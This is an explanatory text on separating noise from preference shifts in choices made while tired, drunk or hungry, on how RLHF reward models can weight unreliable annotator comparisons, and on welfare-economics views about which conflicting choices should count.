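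## How should the behavioural evidence decide which model to use?

An observer who knows when someone was impaired still has to work out what the impairment changed. The most useful evidence comes from offering the person the same choices when impaired and unimpaired, because the possible explanations predict different changes in the log odds.

| What the impaired state does | Effect on the log odds | Can it reverse a majority? | Choices that reveal it |
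|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers β | All shrink towards zero by the same factor | No | Pairs with small and large gaps in value |
| Causes lapses | Shrink most where the choice was clearest | No | Choices with very high stakes |
| Reduces planning depth | Change only where good and bad consequences are several steps away | Yes | Easy and hard-to-foresee versions of one choice |
| Creates a false belief | Change only where the belief matters | Yes | The same choice with the facts stated |
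| Shifts preferences | Move towards whatever the person now wants more | Yes | Pairs that differ in how much of it they offer |

High stakes reveal lapses because, unlike Boltzmann errors, lapses don't become rarer as the stakes rise.

Shallower planning does not impair simple choices. A tired chess player who takes undefended pieces as reliably as ever but falls into traps three moves deep is probably planning fewer moves ahead. Impatience can also make people neglect delayed consequences, so a good test varies the number of steps someone has to think through while keeping the delay the same.

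### Noise or a shift?

Suppose Omar chooses between a safer and a riskier lottery ticket in each of three pairs, 100 times sober and 100 times impaired.

| Pair | Riskier choices, sober | Riskier choices, impaired | Log odds, sober | Log odds, impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 95 | 2 | 2.9 |
| B | 73 | 88 | 1 | 2.0 |
| C | 27 | 50 | −1 | 0 |

To keep the calculation simple, treat the sober log odds as known. A noise-only model multiplies all three by the same number k, the ratio of Omar's impaired β to his sober β. The observer picks the k that maximises the log-likelihood,

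Σ [n·log p + (100 − n)·log(1 − p)],

where n is the number of riskier choices he made in a pair while impaired, and p is the probability that the model gives to each one.

The best value is k = 1.07, which implies almost no impairment. This value is a compromise, because pair A alone would imply that β had risen by half, pair B that it had doubled, and pair C that it had fallen to zero. With k = 1.07, the model predicts 90, 74 and 26 riskier choices, which is close to Omar's sober behaviour but far from the choices it was fitted to.

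A shift model adds the same number to all three log odds. Adding 1 gives 3, 2 and 0, which predicts 95, 88 and 50 riskier choices. Its log-likelihood is about 21 higher than the noise-only model's, which means Omar's impaired choices are more than a billion times more probable under the shift model. Each model has one adjustable number, so the shift model's better fit isn't due to extra flexibility.

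An observer can also fit both changes together by modelling the log odds as k times the sober value plus a shift. The best estimates of k and the shift are both about 1, with a rough 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.3 for each. The interval for the shift excludes zero, but the interval for k is wide enough that β could still have fallen by a quarter.

In practice, the sober log odds are uncertain too. If the observer has to estimate them from only the 100 sober choices in each pair, the shift model's advantage drops to about 8 units, or 4,000 to 1. Fitting the noise-only model also gives the strange result that Omar's β was about 50% higher when he was impaired.

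Most of the evidence comes from pair C, the only one in which sober Omar usually chooses the safe option. Without it, the shift model's advantage is only 0.9 units, because a higher β and a new taste for risk both predict more risky choices in pairs A and B. Separating noise from a shift therefore requires some pairs in which the sober person usually takes the risk and some in which he usually doesn't.

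### Similar consistency, more risk

Omar's results resemble those of Castillo and colleagues, whose sleepy participants took more risk than the others but contradicted themselves no more often. In a noise-only model, only β can change to account for both findings. A fall in β large enough to change how much risk people took should also have made them less consistent, and without a change in β the model can't explain the extra risk. Clumsiness with the mouse is also an unlikely explanation, since the sleepy participants were no more likely to choose allocations at the extreme ends of the budget line.

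The extra risk-taking is less certain than the main result suggests. When Castillo and colleagues controlled for sex and estimated the uncertainty by resampling their data, the effect of sleepiness had a p-value of 0.062.

*Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* tested the same people rested and after a night without sleep. It found no significant change in attitudes to risk. For gambles with possible gains, the average measure of risk aversion was 0.48 when people were rested and 0.52 when sleep-deprived. But this comparison included only 21 people, and a rough 95% interval allows for a fall of about a third. The two measurements correlated at 0.78, so the most cautious people when rested were usually among the most cautious without sleep, but a high correlation can't rule out a shift that affects everyone equally.

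Even a clear shift doesn't show that someone wanted the extra risk. Omar's log odds would also rise if drink made him overestimate his chances of winning. If the riskier tickets all had the same prize, and he overestimated each one's chance of winning by ten percentage points, his log odds would rise equally in all three pairs. They could also rise because he stopped thinking about what he might lose or developed a habit of pressing the button for the riskier ticket.

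Researchers can test some of these possibilities by varying how risky the riskier option is. *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, a study of a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, distinguishes between changes in how people trade risk against reward, in their general bias towards gambling, and in the randomness of their choices. A general bias adds the same amount to the log odds of choosing any gamble, whereas a greater tolerance for risk adds more when the possible outcomes are further apart. So if the riskier ticket in pair C added twice as much variance as the one in pair A, and Omar's log odds still rose by 1 in both, a general bias would be the better explanation.

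False beliefs need a separate test. The researcher could ask Omar to estimate his chances of winning before he chooses, or replace the lottery with a coin toss whose odds he is unlikely to misjudge. If his extra risk-taking disappears with the coin, he was probably misjudging the odds.

### When errors look like a preference

The opposite mistake is to take random error for a new attitude to risk, as with Nadia's lotteries. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they measure attitudes to risk with a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery in which the riskier one gradually improves. They usually count the safe choices and treat a higher count as greater risk aversion.

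Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, used two lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, each with two equally likely prizes. In the first list, the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, while the riskier one paid 5 or a larger prize that rose from 60 to 220. In the second, the safer lottery paid 25 or 45 crowns, and the larger prize in the riskier one rose from 40 to 215.

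Suppose the value of x crowns to Omar is x^0.7, which makes him mildly averse to risk. If he never makes a mistake, he chooses the safer lottery three times on the first list and seven times on the second. Now suppose he lapses in a proportion e of his choices and picks either lottery with equal probability. If he would make n safe choices without lapses, the expected number with them is

n(1 − e/2) + (10 − n)(e/2) = n + e(5 − n).

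Lapses therefore pull the number of safe choices towards five. If drink makes him lapse half the time, he averages four safe choices on the first list and six on the second. A researcher using the first list would conclude that drink had made him more cautious, while one using the second would conclude that it had made him bolder.

Andersson and colleagues found opposite results of this kind in a large sample of Danish adults. They measured cognitive ability with 20 pattern-completion puzzles, assuming that people who did worse would also make more errors with the lotteries. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073) and more on the second (0.114). Both correlations are small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). The study compared different people and did not impair anyone, but an impairment that caused lapses would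 bias the lists in the same way.

One remedy is to combine lists that are biased in opposite directions. Another is to fit a model in which error rates can differ between people. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, tried both on the 1,396 people who had completed the two lists. Their model had one parameter for precision and another for lapses. The table shows how much estimated risk aversion changed with each extra puzzle solved.

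| Data | Same error rates for everyone | Error rates vary with ability and other traits |
|---|---|---|
| First list | −0.0148 | −0.0130 |
| Both lists | −0.0088 | −0.0065 |

All the estimates except the last are statistically significant at the 10% level. People with higher scores also lapsed less often, and the researchers conclude that cognitive ability is related to error but not to attitudes to risk.

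That conclusion is stronger than the estimates justify. A 95% interval around the last one runs from about −0.015 to 0.002, which includes both zero and the original estimate from the first list. The results do show that a flexible model can't make up for a lopsided list. On the first list alone, letting error rates vary barely changed the estimate, which remained significant.

When their model assumes that everyone has the same error rates, it also implies that people lapsed in about half of all choices. This is probably too high, because the model gives people with the same measured traits the same underlying attitude to risk and so counts some of the real differences between them as error.

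### Estimating both changes from the same data

Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026), in *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, provide a useful template for separating noise from a shift within the same people. Participants chose between a certain €20 and a gamble that paid R euros with probability P. The model values the gamble at R·w(P), where

w(P) = δP^γ / (δP^γ + (1 − P)^γ),

and sets the log odds of taking it to β·(R·w(P) − 20). Raising δ makes every gamble more attractive, while γ controls how strongly people respond to differences in probability. Each of the three parameters then gets an extra term that applies only in the impaired state. If only the term for β differs from zero, the state has changed precision. If only the term for δ does, it has made gambling more or less attractive.

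They fitted this model to 37 men tested both hungry and fed, and to 40 others tested after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Neither hunger nor sleep loss systematically changed the parameters. After a night without sleep, the men took the gamble 44% of the time, compared with 38% after a normal night (both medians), but the data were only about twice as likely if sleep made no difference as if it did. This evidence is too weak to choose between no effect and a modest one.

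In a much larger sample, Bedder, Vaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Risk taking for potential losses but not gains increases*, found a shift without a detectable change in randomness. The 2,599 people in their analysis had played a gambling game on their phones at two different times of day. When people could only lose points, they took more risk in the later game, and the increase was larger the further apart the two times were. This effect was tiny, with a correlation of 0.057, and there was no such pattern when people could only gain points. β did not change significantly (p = 0.31).

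To find out what had changed, Bedder and colleagues fitted models in which only one parameter could differ between the two games, then simulated choices from each. When only sensitivity to the size of losses could change, the simulated players took more risk with losses later in the day, as the real ones had. When only loss aversion could change, they didn't. (Loss aversion is how much losses weigh compared with equal gains.)

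This comparison rules out one explanation, but random error could still contribute. The model has a single β for gains and losses, so it can't represent people becoming careless only about losses. Lower sensitivity to losses also brings the values of different losses closer together, so choices between them become less precise even if β stays the same.

### Checking the model before trusting it

A researcher can test a model on simulated agents before collecting data. In this method, called parameter recovery, the researcher chooses values for β and the shift, simulates an agent making the planned choices, and checks whether fitting the model recovers those values. It helps to simulate agents whose β falls, agents whose preferences shift, and agents with both changes, then fit every model to each.

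For Omar's three pairs, with the sober log odds known, the results depend heavily on how many choices he makes.

| What really changed | Average advantage of the correct model, 100 choices per pair | With 10 choices per pair |
|---|---|---|
| β halved | 12 units | 1 unit |
| All log odds rose by 1 | 21 units | 2 units |

With only ten choices per pair, the wrong model would often fit better by chance. The researcher can find this out in an afternoon, before depriving any participants of sleep.

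Parameter recovery can also expose a fault in the model itself. In a common formula, the value of x crowns is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ (unrelated to the γ in the previous formula) means greater aversion to risk. When γ is very high, all the values are close to zero, and so are the differences between them. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who hates risk would then choose almost at random. To avoid this, Andersson and colleagues put the random variation in γ itself. Simulations can also catch simpler confusions. Geysen and colleagues describe a higher β as more random choice, but in their equation a higher β makes choices follow value more closely.

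The order of the sessions also matters. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times without any feedback. In the last round, 57.5% chose as if maximising a stable utility function, nearly twice as many as in the first. If everyone did the sober session first, practice could hide a loss of precision in the impaired session, so half the participants should start impaired.

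Dohmen and Gerasimou also found that some apparent inconsistency could reflect indifference. Someone who likes two lotteries equally may reasonably choose one today and the other tomorrow. Omar's 50 risky choices in pair C could therefore mean either indifference or random choice. Only his choices in the other two pairs show that he wasn't picking at random.

Predicting choices left out of the fitting is a harder test of a model than matching the choices it was fitted to. The noise-only and shift models fit Omar's impaired choices in pairs A and B almost equally well. For pair C, the noise-only model then predicts 15 risky choices in 100 and the shift model predicts 49, compared with the 50 he made.

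The observer can hold out a whole state in the same way, for example by fitting the models to evenings when Omar had nothing or two drinks and predicting his choices after four. The observer then has to specify in each model how the effect grows with the number of drinks. For example, if two drinks add 0.5 to his log odds, a shift proportional to the number of drinks would add 1 after four. It is better to hold out whole evenings than scattered choices, because choices from one evening share conditions that the observer hasn't measured, such as how well Omar slept. Accurate predictions still wouldn't prove that the inferred preferences are right, since Shah and colleagues' network predicted actions well even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

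When the data don't clearly favour one model but the observer has to act, **averaging over models** avoids treating a narrow winner as certain. Each model's prediction is weighted by its probability. Suppose the observer has seen only pairs A and B and initially considered the two models equally likely. The shift model's advantage of 0.9 units makes it about 2.5 times as probable as the other, so the weights are roughly 71% and 29%. The averaged prediction for pair C is 40 risky choices in 100.

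The same weights can guide an assistant that chooses for Omar while he is impaired. In pair C, the noise-only model implies that he still prefers the safer ticket, and the shift model, if the shift is a real change in what he wants, implies that he is indifferent, so the assistant can pick the safer ticket without settling which model is right. In a pair where his sober log odds were −0.5, the models would imply opposite preferences, and the average would favour the riskier ticket by only 0.2. The assistant would then do better to gather more evidence or leave the choice until he is sober.

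Averaging can't help if every model on the list is wrong, so the observer should also compare each model's predictions with the raw choice rates. The noise-only model fitted to all three pairs predicts 26 risky choices in pair C, with a standard error of about 4. Omar made 50, which would be enough to reject that model even if nobody had thought of the shift model.

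## How is uneven reliability handled in human feedback that trains language models?

Companies that build chatbots also infer preferences from choices. They pay people (annotators) to compare pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to write the kind of answer that annotators pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators get tired, they hurry, and misleading questions confuse them, but RLHF usually gives every comparison the same β.

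### How comparisons train a reward model

A language model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and an annotator picks one. A second neural network, the reward model, gives each answer a score r(x, y). Developers assume that annotators follow the Boltzmann rule, with r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) as the gap in value, and adjust the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring answers.

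*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out what this assumes. Each annotator has their own value for each answer and chooses based on that value plus a random error. The errors have the same spread, τ, for everyone, which gives the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/τ. Annotators can therefore have different preferences, but they all report them with the same precision. Developers then pool all the comparisons to fit a single reward model, so they ignore the differences in preferences too.

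A wrong constant β only rescales the scores, so its value hardly matters here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers would need a calibration task with known rewards to find the true value.

β matters when it varies between comparisons, because it controls how much each one counts. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a comparison's effect on the gap between their scores is proportional to β, so a comparison with β = 0.1 has a tenth of the influence of one with β = 1.

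### Lowering β for choices that look biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues set β separately for each comparison. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read that Linda is outspoken and cared about social justice as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it can't be more probable than the first.

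A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = logistic(k·(θ − D)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β is 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. β should be near 0 for an annotator who answers the Linda problem incorrectly and near 1 for one who answers it correctly.

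The researchers used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. CogBias supplied about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and BRU supplied 205 covering eight. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer (or, in CogBias, the least biased one) and one that a biased person would favour. No human annotators took part. Instead, the researchers simulated people who usually fall for the bias by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

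They trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on these labels, then tested it on new questions. After training with the varying β, it chose the correct answer on CogBias 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed β. The table shows how the results changed with the mix of labels.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with varying β |
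|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. Training with the varying β did not significantly change Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness.

The BRU results are less impressive. Accuracy was 49.2% with the varying β and 9–10% with a fixed one, but guessing between two answers would average 50%, and the test had only 21 questions.

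### When can one correct label outweigh three biased ones?

Let g be the reward model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the biased one. If correct labels get β_c and biased labels get β_b, training on one question minimises

−log logistic(β_c·g) − 3·log logistic(−β_b·g).

The slope of this expression at g = 0 is (3β_b − β_c)/2. Because the expression is convex, its minimum lies at a positive g only if this slope is negative, so β_c must be more than three times β_b.

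No constant β can meet this condition. If β is the same for all four labels, the best fit is g = −log(3)/β, which favours the biased answer whatever β is. This explains why the researchers got equally poor results with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.

The correct answer doesn't always win when the judge gives the biased answer a higher D. With θ = 0.4, if D is 0.05 for the correct answer and 0.25 for the biased one, both values of β are close to 1 and the biased answer still wins. If D is 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the ratio of the two βs is about 20, and g is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer.

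The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it gives β = 1 to the answer it accepts and β = 0 to the other, and the reward model learns one general tendency for each type of bias. If there are three biased labels for each correct one and the judge is right about a proportion q of the questions, the correct labels have a total weight of q and the biased ones 3(1 − q). The correct labels outweigh the biased ones only if q is above 75%. With five biased labels for each correct one, q has to be above 83%.

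The results by type of bias fit this calculation well. For the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the varying β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, it raised accuracy by at most 1 point.

Horter and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their method is fairly insensitive to the judge's mistakes. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the gap between the two βs was still larger, on average, when the judge was right than when it was wrong. But they did not retrain the model with these noisy scores, and their comparison doesn't account for how often the judge is wrong or how many labels are biased. At 57% accuracy, the simple calculation gives the correct answers a weight of 0.57 and the biased ones 1.29, so the method would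 probably fail.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the judge's knowledge rather than the labels. With one biased label for each correct one, the labels contain no information about which answer is right, so the reward model can learn this only from the judge. Accuracy in this case was 82.7%, close to the judge's own 82.2% on validation questions. With three biased labels for each correct one, most labels favor the wrong answer, and ignoring them would probably have worked better than reweighting them. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone.

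The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to find where the judge's scores were systematically backwards, and reversed them there.

### Weighting choices after seeing them

Horter and colleagues describe β as the annotator's rationality, but in their formula β depends on which answer the annotator chose. In a model of a noisy annotator, β describes the annotator before the choice, and the probabilities of the possible choices add up to 1. With g = 2 and βs of 0.95 and 0.05, their formula gives the correct answer a probability of 0.87 and the biased one 0.48, which add up to more than 1, so it is not a model of a noisy annotator.

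The method is better understood as selective weighting, in which developers give less weight to choices they distrust. This can be useful, but the size of g no longer measures how strongly anyone prefers an answer. A larger k would widen the gap between the two βs and so increase g, even if the annotators made the same choices.

The researchers also tried a β that depended only on the question. On BRU this gave 9.4% accuracy, no better than the 9.9% from a fixed β. The three-to-one condition predicts this failure, because all the labels for a question then get the same β.

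Information about the question can still help if the model uses it in another way. Suppose a misleading question makes the annotator pick the biased answer with probability π, whatever she would prefer on reflection, and otherwise she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. Suppose also that the correct answer is worth either 1 more or 1 less to the annotator than the biased one. If π = 0.7, a correct label favours the first possibility by 7.4 to 1, while a biased label favours the second by 1.3 to 1. One correct label and three biased ones therefore favour the first by 3.3 to 1. From the same labels, a model with β = 2 and no allowance for misleading questions would favour the second by 55 to 1.

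This model gives more weight to correct choices because someone who falls for the trap can't make them. Its probabilities also add up to 1. But the conclusion depends on π. At π = 0.4 the same four labels are almost evenly balanced, so the observer needs a good estimate of how misleading each question is.

### Varying β by difficulty

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the usual formula according to how well they expect an annotator's choice to match the annotator's real preferences. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment uses signs of difficulty, such as clicks and time spent, or a model's prediction of the comparison's difficulty. Singhal and colleagues report that the resulting reward models give more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

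A β based on difficulty can change what a reward model learns from many questions together, though it can't reverse the majority on a single question. Suppose annotators compare short, accurate answers with long, inaccurate ones. In 100 easy comparisons, they pick the accurate answer 80 times. In 300 hard ones, they can't check the facts and pick it only 105 times. They therefore pick the accurate answer in 46% of all comparisons, so a reward model that applies one rule to all 400 will favour longer answers.

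Suppose the hard comparisons get β = 0.1 and the easy ones β = 1. At equal scores, the easy comparisons pull towards accuracy with a strength of 80 − 50 = 30 and the hard ones towards length with a strength of 0.1 × (150 − 105) = 4.5, so the reward model favours accuracy. This works because annotators are usually right on the easy comparisons, whereas the simulated labels in Horter and colleagues' main experiment were mostly wrong on every question.

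### Varying β by annotator

When annotators share the same values, those values serve the same purpose as an anchor choice, so the annotators' choices show who is more precise. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) use this in *Relatively Rational* to estimate the values of the options together with the ratios of the annotators' βs. They need no calibration task because they estimate only the ratios of the βs.

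In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues let each annotator's β be negative, so that a reward model can learn from someone who reliably picks the worse option. This makes the reversed explanation possible again, with the sign of every score and every β flipped. Their method starts with equal trust in every annotator, so the majority decides the direction. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who was usually wrong, but never with one reliable annotator and three who were usually wrong.

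They also simulated an annotator who was reliable on a random subset of comparisons and usually wrong on the rest. The method gave this annotator a β near zero or slightly above it, which is a reasonable average but makes little use of the reliable comparisons. Any method that gives each person a single β has the same problem with an annotator who works carefully in the morning and carelessly in the afternoon. Developers could treat each session as a separate annotator, but they would then have fewer comparisons for estimating each β.

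Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated teachers who each had a speciality, and found that none was reliable when comparing two clips from different specialities. They tried to avoid such comparisons by choosing similar clips. The average reward rose slightly in the walking task, from 890 to 950, but fell in the pole-balancing task, from 756 to 580. They suggest that similar clips may give the reward model too little information, although five runs per method are too few to be sure.

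Annotators can choose inconsistently because they value different things in different cases, as well as through carelessness. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) combines several reward models instead of using one that averages conflicting choices, including conflicts within a single annotator's choices. This suits annotators whose values vary by case, but it could also treat a tired annotator's errors as another set of preferences.

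### Do annotators get worse as they tire?

There is little direct evidence about fatigue in annotators, and the closest study concerns labelling, not comparing answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled over 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement, measured by κ (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. Two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

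Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, as people might if they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Lapses in which students picked any of the five labels at random could account for the whole decline only if each student's lapse rate rose from about 4% to 22%, and they would also have produced many disagreements involving the mixed and indeterminate labels, which stayed rare. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The students' standards for that distinction may have diverged, which a lower β would not describe well.

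Fatigue isn't the only possible cause. The students labelled the later batches over more days, during a period of deadlines and tests. κ was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The study can't separate the effects of time on the task, pressure from coursework and changes in how the students worked. Tired people can also agree on a wrong label, so high agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

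Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality in this study. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped. Response-time methods might still help, but fast choices aren't necessarily bad ones.

*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that accounts for fatigue when assigning work. Its designers found no figures in their sources for how much fatigue affects particular labelling tasks, so they assumed a percentage drop, such as 2% at each stage of the working day.

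Horter and colleagues did not test temporary impairment. Their judge receives the question, the answers and the choice, but no information about the annotator's condition. If an annotator makes the same choice on the same question at the start and end of a long shift, both choices get the same β.

The two problems may interact, because people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure, as Horter and colleagues point out. To test this, researchers could give annotators misleading questions and equally difficult straightforward ones at the start and end of a shift. Accuracy should fall on both kinds if tiredness only adds random error, but mainly on the misleading questions if it makes people easier to mislead. In the second case, tired annotators might choose the biased answer most of the time, and giving their choices a lower β would not correct the result.

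## Which choices should count when a person chooses differently in different states?

An observer could know exactly how drink changes Nadia's choices and still not know which choice to act on. Suppose that at six o'clock, while sober, she tells a delivery app to bring her noodles at midnight. At midnight she is drunk and asks for a kebab instead, as she does on almost every such night. A switch this regular isn't random error. Drink may make her forget that kebabs give her heartburn, making the second order a mistake. Or she may remember the heartburn and, for the next half-hour, want the kebab anyway. With a good decision model, the observer might be able to tell which explanation is true. But if she really does want different things at six and at midnight, a better model will describe both wishes more accurately without determining which one to act on.

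The choice a person makes when calmer isn't always the one that should count. Food is worth more to a hungry man than to one who has just eaten, so an assistant that ignored his hunger would serve him badly. Calm people can also be ignorant of what they will face. Omar has never had a tooth drilled, and the day before his appointment he tells the dentist that he won't need an anaesthetic. Once the drilling starts, he asks for one. Almost everyone would want the dentist to give it to him.

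An observer has four main options when a person chooses differently in different states. The observer can refuse to overrule any choice, count only choices made in good conditions, treat the person's wishes in each state as valid in that state, or follow what the person endorses on reflection.

### Refusing to overrule any choice

The case for never overruling a choice is that nobody but Nadia has the standing to decide which of her wishes is the real one. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) make this idea precise. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of her choices.

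Suppose the app also sells salad, and Nadia never picks it, drunk or sober, when she could have noodles or a kebab. By this criterion, both are better for her than salad, and an app that brought her salad for the sake of her health would be going against her choices in both states. But neither noodles nor kebab is better than the other, since she picks each in one of her states. The app still has to bring something at midnight, and whatever it brings will overrule one of her two orders. The criterion doesn't settle the question of Omar's anaesthetic either.

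Random error causes a further problem. Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose every option at least occasionally, so if someone ordered salad while drunk just once in a thousand orders, that would stop the criterion from ranking noodles above salad. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion comes close to the ordinary one when people depart only slightly from the best choice. Their result covers someone who always picks something nearly as good as the best option, but not someone who very occasionally picks something much worse. The observer therefore needs a model of random error before applying the criterion to real data.

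Bernheim and Rangel also allow an observer to leave some choices out. When fewer choices count, the criterion can rank more options. For example, it would rank noodles first if the midnight orders didn't count.

### Choices made in good conditions

Leaving out a choice requires a reason, and the best one is that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. A visitor who steps in front of a bus this way has no wish to be hit, but mistakenly believes the road is clear and chooses sensibly given that belief.

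The most developed example is drug use. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue that addicts often use drugs by mistake, because experience has sensitised them to cues in their surroundings. They later explain that one of the brain's systems learns which cues predict a reward, and that repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when those cues are present. They therefore leave out choices made near the cues and rely on the person's other choices, such as arrangements made in advance to avoid the drug. But in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they describe addictive consumption as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue, so an observer would need to know whether a cue was present each time.

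This approach handles Omar's case well. He badly misjudged the pain when he refused the anaesthetic, so the observer should leave out that calm choice and keep the one he made in the chair. Nadia's midnight order doesn't count if drink made her forget the heartburn. If she remembered it and ordered the kebab anyway, both orders count and the conflict remains.

Being drunk isn't enough to show that she misunderstood a choice between two dinners, since the drinkers in Burghart and colleagues' study were about as consistent as sober people. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing what the person knows, so the app could ask her at midnight how she felt after her last kebab. Even a correct answer wouldn't be conclusive, because she could know this without thinking about it when she orders, just as the visitors to Britain know which way the traffic comes from but aren't thinking about it. Reminding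 her on the order screen would be a better test. If she reads the reminder and still orders the kebab, it is hard to call the order a mistake.

The charge of paternalism is serious here, because an observer who may discard choices made in bad conditions could label a person confused merely for making a choice the observer dislikes, such as eating a kebab at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel have a good reply. They require evidence about how the person took in the information, rather than whether the choice was wise, and they replace the discarded choice with another choice by the same person. Where people disagree about whether to discard a choice, they can check how much the conclusion depends on it.

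That reply works for Nadia, who has ordered plenty of dinners sober, but not for someone with severe dementia, who may make no choices in good conditions. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other people must then judge, and suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound, which is a limited form of paternalism.

### Wishes that are valid in their own state

If Nadia remembers the heartburn, the case for the kebab is strong, because she will be drunk and hungry when she eats it and was neither when she ordered noodles at six. Bernheim and Rangel mention the view that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment, and think about it too intellectually from a distance. On this view, Nadia should get the kebab and Omar the anaesthetic.

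To apply this view, we must separate the state in which someone chooses from the state in which they live with the result. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person is choosing, so soup for a hungry person and soup for a full one are different goods. To decide which conditions belong to the option, they ask what would change if somebody else made the decision. If the app chose Nadia's dinner, she would still be drunk when she ate it, so her state at dinner belongs to the option. Her state when ordering does not, because it would no longer affect the choice.

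One could count both kinds of choice, and treat a kebab that Nadia orders drunk as a different good from one that she orders sober. Her choices would then never conflict. But a kebab that the app orders would be a third good, so the app could learn nothing from her choices about whether to order one.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, varied the two states separately. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. Some chose their snack just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. The table shows how many chose chocolate, crisps or nuts over fruit.

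| | Will be hungry when the snack arrives | Will have just had lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 44% |
| Just had lunch when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People choosing food for a week later allowed for how hungry they would be then, which changed their choices by 30 points or more. Their hunger while choosing also affected their choices, although it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. Hungry people chose too much junk food for a time when they would be full, 18 points more than people who were already full. People who had just eaten chose too little for a time when they would be hungry, 22 points less than people who were already hungry.

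George Loewenstein, a behavioural economist, calls such failures to imagine oneself in another state **empathy gaps**. In one of his experiments, which Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they didn't foresee how curious they would become. In another, people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt, the same mistake Omar made.

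The snack experiment suggests that the gap is about equally wide in both directions, so people generally don't forecast better in a calm state than in an aroused one. However, the researchers used time of day as a proxy for hunger, and people may also have been more tired in the late afternoon. An assistant could sensibly give most weight to choices made in the state the person will be in when they experience the result. When a hungry man shops for the week, the assistant should rely on what he buys when he has eaten.

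The rule gives no clear answer when the result outlasts the state. Suppose the kebab is worth 2 more than noodles to Nadia while she is drunk, and the heartburn is worth −3 to her the next day. If both numbers are on the same scale, noodles are better by 1. If her drunken enjoyment counts w times as much, the kebab is better whenever w is above 1.5. We can't infer w from anchor choices, because they can't distinguish a drunk Nadia who cares less about everything from one who chooses less precisely. We can't infer it from her ratings of how she feels either, unless we assume that 8 out of 10 means the same to her drunk as sober. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* likewise concludes that measuring well-being directly faces serious conceptual difficulties.

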